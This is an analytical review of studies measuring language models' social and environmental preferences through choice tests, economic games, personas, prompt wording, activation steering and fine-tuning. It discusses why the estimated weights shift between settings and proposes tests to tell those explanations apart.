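Abels and colleagues asked whether weights from standard choice tests predict what the same language model does when a partner is also making choices. They used three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B from Google, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba. Each model answered the battery of fifteen tests, in which it divided money with a passive recipient or gave up money for an environmental cause. It also played three games of one to five rounds, receiving 10 tokens in each round:

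- In the public goods game, each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor and also pays the partner.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock. Each one's effort lowers the return on the other's, and taking too much makes the stock collapse.

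Every outcome had a payoff for the model, a payoff for the partner and an environmental result, so one utility function could cover the tests and the games. The partner followed a fixed rule, such as copying the model's last choice. The prompt included that rule, which removed most of the uncertainty about what the model expected the partner to do.

A low contribution in an early round could still come from a lack of foresight instead of selfishness. Abels and colleagues therefore let the model consider all remaining rounds on some decisions and only the current round on others. If *h* is the probability of considering only the current round and ε is the lapse rate, the probability of an action is

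P = (1 − ε)[(1 − *h*)P(all rounds) + *h*P(one round)] + ε/11,

because there are eleven possible actions. Each P on the right is a logit probability with the same precision. Two further parameters reduce the value of later rounds and add a tendency to repeat the previous action.

In the first comparison, the models received no instructions about what to value. All three put about half of their material weight on the recipient in the choice tests, but almost none on the partner in any of the games. The weight on the payoff gap was close to zero throughout, so in Charness–Rabin terms both ρ and σ fell from about 0.5 to about 0. The environmental weight also fell, from high in the tests to near zero for all three models in the common-pool game and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

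These weights imply very different behaviour. Suppose each token contributed in the last round of a public goods game returns 0.7 to the model and gives the partner 0.8, so the model loses 0.3 per token. Leaving the environment aside, the model should contribute if its weight on the partner is above 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. It should therefore contribute all 10 tokens if the weight is 0.5 and none if it is zero.

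Abels and colleagues used the parameters fitted to the choice tests to predict the outcomes of final rounds, where the models had no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money instead of dividing it more evenly, as predicted from the tests.

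### Why did the weights change?

The final-round result rules out poor planning as the whole explanation, but several others remain.

The other person in the tests is passive, while the partner in the games acts and may have contributed nothing. The utility function has no reciprocity term, so a model that stops giving weight to an uncooperative partner would appear to give less weight to everyone. The prompt also describes the partner's behaviour as a mechanical rule, and a model may reasonably give less weight to the earnings of something that looks like a program.

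The environmental stakes also differ. Tokens in the tests go to a non-profit organisation or pay for retiring emission permits, while the environmental result in the games is a number of experimental units with no stated physical meaning. A model that values cutting emissions has little reason to give anything up for these units, so its environmental weight could fall without any change in its concern for the environment.

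The amount of reasoning may also have differed between the games and the choice tests. Abels and colleagues ran the choice tests at low reasoning effort but do not state the setting for the games. A difference could matter because Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning before an answer changed estimated risk aversion in all four models they tested.

Finally, a dictator menu looks like a test of generosity, so models may give socially approved answers, while a resource problem with several numerical rules looks like a calculation.

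One experiment could separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of the rest of the game. Suppose the partner contributes 5 in the public goods example above. If the model contributes *x*, it earns 14 − 0.3*x* and the partner earns 8.5 + 0.8*x*. A researcher could list the eleven possible payoff pairs, from 14/8.5 to 11/16.5, and ask the model to choose one, with a passive recipient in place of the partner. If the model chose 11/16.5 from the list but contributed nothing in the game, its weight would depend on the description or on the partner's role. If it chose 14/8.5 there too, the payoffs in the original tests would be the more likely cause. Adding the partner, the rule and the environmental units back one at a time would show which matters.

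### Preferences given by instruction

The preferences of the models in the first comparison were unknown, so nobody could tell whether the tests or the games estimated them better. Abels and colleagues therefore repeated the tests and games with 24 personas, short descriptions of what the model should care about. The personas covered money, equality and the environment, alone and in combination. Some favoured larger payoff gaps, and those that valued money differed in how they divided that concern between the model and the other person. One persona was indifferent to everything, which left 23 with a numerical target.

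The estimates followed the targets closely overall, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the choice tests. However, these correlations pool all the weights, and many of the targets are extreme. The average estimates for individual targets show that the method was less precise for some of them.

| Weight | Target | Games | Choice tests |
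|---|---|---|---|
| Share of material concern for the other person | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Share of material concern for the other person | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment | 1 | 0.42 to 0.99 | 0.95 |

The games distinguished a selfish persona from an altruistic one very well, but barely distinguished a money weight of one third from one half. The environmental persona's estimate was only 0.42 in the common-pool game, compared with 0.88 and 0.99 in the other games. This may be because the stock can regenerate, so several levels of effort could leave it equally full.

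The estimated weights may differ from the targets even when a model follows its instructions, because the prompts describe the targets without numbers and the wording does not always match them. One persona has equal targets for money and the environment, but its prompt includes the statement that the environment receives "particularly strong consideration", so a model that followed the prompt literally would miss the target. Each persona had only one wording, so the data cannot separate the effects of wording from a failure to follow the instructions.

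Held-out choices provide some evidence that the differences between the estimated weights and their targets were systematic. Abels and colleagues divided the scenarios of each game into four groups and predicted each group from the other three, keeping all repetitions of a scenario together. They compared their full fit with one that fixed the preference weights at their targets and estimated only planning, noise and habit. The full fit predicted better on all six measures in every game. If the estimates had missed the targets only because of sampling noise, the fit with fixed weights should have predicted at least as well.

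### Carrying a fit to another game

Abels and colleagues then applied all the parameters fitted in one game (the weights, precision, planning and habit) to another game without adjusting them. The program recalculated the value of each action under the new rules. Their benchmark was a planner that followed the persona's target weights with almost no mistakes.

The transferred fit predicted the model's choice at least as often as this planner in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It was slightly less accurate than the planner in transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen, and from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse. Fits from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best to the other two games. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because it shares a feature with each of them, a private cost of contributing and a shared loss to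 avoid.

The transferred fits had a much larger advantage in log-likelihood, but this is weak evidence about the weights. The planner makes almost no mistakes, so each unexpected choice sharply lowers its log-likelihood. The fits allow for lapses, which improves their score even if their weights are no better. Accuracy is a fairer comparison because it depends only on which action is most likely under each method.

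There is better evidence that the weights themselves carry over between games. For the same model and persona, weights estimated in one game generally tracked those in another about as closely as the persona's targets did, and sometimes more closely, as was usually the case for inequality. Some departures from the instructions therefore recurred across games. Weights from the choice tests generally tracked those in the games less closely, especially for money and the environment.

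However, Abels and colleagues scored these predictions only for models with personas. The prompts for both games included the same paragraph about what to value, so similar choices may reflect that shared instruction rather than a preference the model has without it. Without personas, the weight on the partner was near zero in all three games, which is evidence of consistency, but nobody scored predictions from one game to another. A clearer test would leave out the personas, transfer only the preference weights, and estimate precision and planning separately in each game. It would also use partners whose behaviour the model has to predict, because all the partners so far followed disclosed rules.

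### The same payoffs in other words

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models a dictator game in ten neutral wordings and repeated each one ten times. They then varied the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message), the amount of money or the unit, using eight versions of each. The most common result was an equal split. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely departed from it under any condition, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini varied much more. Gemini was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

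A utility function that depends only on payoffs cannot explain why a model chooses differently when the same currency has a different name. With a linear function and a price of 1, a model gives away more than half only if σ, its weight on someone who is ahead, is above 1/2. Gemini, Grok and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money. If changing a word moves a model from an equal split to giving away most of the money, its σ must rise from below 1/2 to above it.

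The system prompt mattered as well. Short prompts such as "You are an assistant" usually made little difference. The long prompts that DeepSeek and xAI wrote for their own products made several other models more generous, but the one for Claude had little effect. A weight estimated under a one-line system prompt may therefore not describe the same model inside a product. (The paper is inconsistent about Llama 3, which it lists both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed.)

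The stability of DeepSeek's and Claude's choices is weaker evidence of a fixed weight than it seems, because an equal split at a price of 1 fits a wide range of weights. Einwiller and colleagues also pool all ten wordings in the distributions they show, so the effect of wording cannot be separated from sampling noise. Estimating a separate weight for each wording, from menus with several prices, would avoid both problems.

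How much it matters that weights shift with wording depends on the comparison a researcher wants to make. Suppose true weights vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, and wording shifts each model's weight with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each model is tested with one random wording, 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.1²), or 80 percent, of the variance between models reflects real differences. If the standard deviation from wording is 0.3 instead, the share falls to 31 percent, and a ranking of models would mostly reflect which wording each one received.

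### Changing the role and hiding the game

Cook and colleagues found that a model's offers in a dictator game depended heavily on the role it played. In one version, the model advised Player A. In another, it read about Player A in the third person and then took that role. In a third, the prompt addressed it directly as a participant. The table shows the average offers implied by their regressions when the prompt did not ask for a justification.

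| Model | Adviser | Takes the role of Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

An adviser might have good reasons to favour its client, so a change from the first column to the second is not necessarily inconsistent. The difference between the last two columns is harder to explain, because the model has the same role and payoffs in both.

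Cook and colleagues also disguised the game, a method they call prompt masking. In one disguise, a currency trader can offer a buyer a position at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price, so the most profitable discount is zero, like the most profitable gift in the original game. The disguises generally moved offers towards zero, especially when they made the other party more anonymous and the task less like dividing a sum. In the currency versions, the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

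Judging from the models' written reasoning, Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly because it leads the models away from the academic literature on dictator games. But the disguise also changes which behavior seems appropriate, since people expect a trader to seek profit and an institutional buyer is not an obvious recipient of generosity. In the example they print, the model also advises the trader on what to do, and in the undisguised game the adviser's role alone brought the offers of four models in the table close to zero. A disguise that kept the role and the kind of recipient the same would test the effect of recognizing the game more directly.

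The estimates were also unstable in a job-search task. A worker receives a daily benefit until accepting a wage offer, and the lowest wage the worker would accept implies a discount factor, which measures patience. Most models' average discount factors were between 0.2 and 0.8, but estimates for the same model and wording typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. For Mistral Small 3.1, describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate from about 0.18 to 0.64. A stable preference should also stay the same when the payoffs change, but Gemma 3's estimate fell by 0.26 when the benefit was higher than the average wage.

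### Personas without values, and steering

Personas had much less effect in Cook and colleagues' experiment than in Abels and colleagues'. Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 fictional biographies with details such as age, occupation and home town. The biography explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's dictator offers, but only 1 to 6 percent in six other models. Even for Gemma 3, moving the biography between the system prompt and the user's message changed the average offer by about 19 percentage points. In the job-search task, the biographies explained almost none of the variation in Gemma 3's choices.

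This is probably because these biographies do not say how much the person cares about others. A model told that it is a secretary in Dallas has to guess how such a person would play a dictator game, whereas Abels and colleagues' personas state which outcomes matter. Recovering an explicit instruction is therefore an easier test, and success on it does not show that a biography will give a model the preferences of a similar person.

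Cook and colleagues also changed the models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable". They averaged the difference in activations between the two sides to get a control vector, which they added to the model's activations with varying strength. They built the vector from the currency version and then used it in the ordinary dictator game. Depending on its sign, the vector moved offers towards zero or towards half. At extreme strengths, it could move even Gemma 3, which normally offered nothing, towards equal offers.

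The vector's success in a different wording suggests that the models represent something about fairness and self-interest similarly in both wordings. It does not show that the vector changed a weight on payoffs. The vector could equally have strengthened an association with the word "fair", and Cook and colleagues report shifts in offers but no new estimates of guilt or envy. Varying the price of giving would help to separate these two explanations, just as it helps to separate a weight on payoffs from a habit of equal splits. In the job-search task, steering moved Phi 4 across a wide range of patience but had no effect on Gemma 3.

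### Preferences installed by training

Instructions leave some doubt about the exact preference a model should have, but a model can also be trained towards a specific number. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and the levels they estimated afterwards were close to those targets. They present this mainly as a way for people to choose the attitude to risk of a model that makes decisions for them.

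Buchanan and Foster fitted the same function that they had trained the model on, so their result shows only that the method can measure a preference that has the assumed form. It does not show that a model trained to be cautious with investments would also be cautious with a medical decision or a stranger's money.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on small sets of artificial examples, using either a selfish utility function or one with a Kantian term, which gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Training moved the models' choices in economic games towards those implied by the intended function. The researchers then tested the models in two unfamiliar situations, moral dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles and setting prices against a competing seller, and found that the function used in training influenced the outcome in both.

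If a model behaves differently outside the training games, the training had wider effects, but the utility function carried over only if the new choices match its predictions. Suppose, for example, that each of two sellers has no costs and sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. Two selfish sellers each charge 4. Two sellers with Kantian weight κ each charge 12/(3 − κ), which is 4.8 at κ = 0.5 and 6 at κ = 1, the price that maximises their joint profit. Kantian sellers should therefore charge customers more than selfish ones do. If a model trained on Kantian examples charged less than selfish sellers, it might have learned to act in ways that people call moral, but it would not be following the Kantian utility function.

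The same approach can test whether an estimator reports a preference where there is none. A researcher could train one model to maximise a Fehr–Schmidt function with a guilt parameter of 0.7, and another to divide any number of tokens in half, whatever they are worth. Both would offer half in an ordinary dictator game. An analyst who does not know which model is which should be able to tell them apart using menus that vary how much a token is worth to each player. The analyst should pass this test before applying the method to a model whose preferences the researcher did not set.
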